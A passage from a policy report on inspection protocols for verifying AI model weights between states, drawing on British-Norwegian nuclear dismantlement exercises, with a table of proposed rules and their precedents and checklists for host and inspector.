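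A host that also rejects the fallback would be refusing the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that states could presume it indicates a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder rule for its short-notice "challenge" inspections, under which a state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way.

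| Proposed rule | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Every result appears at a fixed time | Sastre's proposal of equal measuring times for warheads |
| No more than two reruns, with the same weights, tasks and seed | None in the British-Norwegian exercises |
| A spare set for the second rerun | Partial: the inspectors in 2010 chose at random from a supply of identical seals |
| Managed access if the equipment keeps failing | Partial: both exercises used managed access, but not to replace failed equipment |
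| Refusal counts as a violation | Nuclear non-proliferation practice |
| The host adds its comments to the inspectors' report | The 2009 exercise |

The rules on reruns have the least precedent because the British and Norwegian teams never had to argue over a failed measurement in their exercises. Planners of a future exercise could easily fill this gap by secretly arranging for the equipment to crash.

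### A checklist for each side

An inspection can be done properly and still end in a "fail", so the two sides should agree on the standard before they begin. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets targets for its test servers in advance, such as estimating an H100's computation from its power use to within 10%. The company also agrees on the rules for publishing results before the attacks begin.

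Both delegations should also sign the items on preparation before the light comes on, because a side that dislikes the result will then have a reason to find fault with the preparation. If an item fails, they should record the failure and decide whether to repeat that step before continuing.

The host could accept the inspection if it can confirm that:

- its laboratory found nothing in the three dismantled sets that was missing from the parts list
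- every attempt to reach the outside from the test machines failed before the weights went in
- the inspectors received only the agreed results, each at its fixed time
- the power record showed no pattern that was absent from the rehearsals
- the number of runs stayed within the limit, and the host has added them to its running total of what could have leaked
- nothing with a memory left the room after the weights entered it.

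The inspector could accept it if it can confirm that:

- the seals and serial numbers matched the records, and inspectors had the chosen set in view from the moment they broke its seals
- the equipment gave the right verdict on every public model, including any trial on a spare set
- there is evidence from outside the test that the declared model is the one the host really uses
- the sealed tasks stayed unreadable to the host until they were inside the machine
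- the equipment gave a "pass" or "fail", which it does only if the weights and the tasks match their hashes
- the report lists every "no result" and what the two sides did about it
- inspectors saw the host destroy all the storage that had held their tasks.
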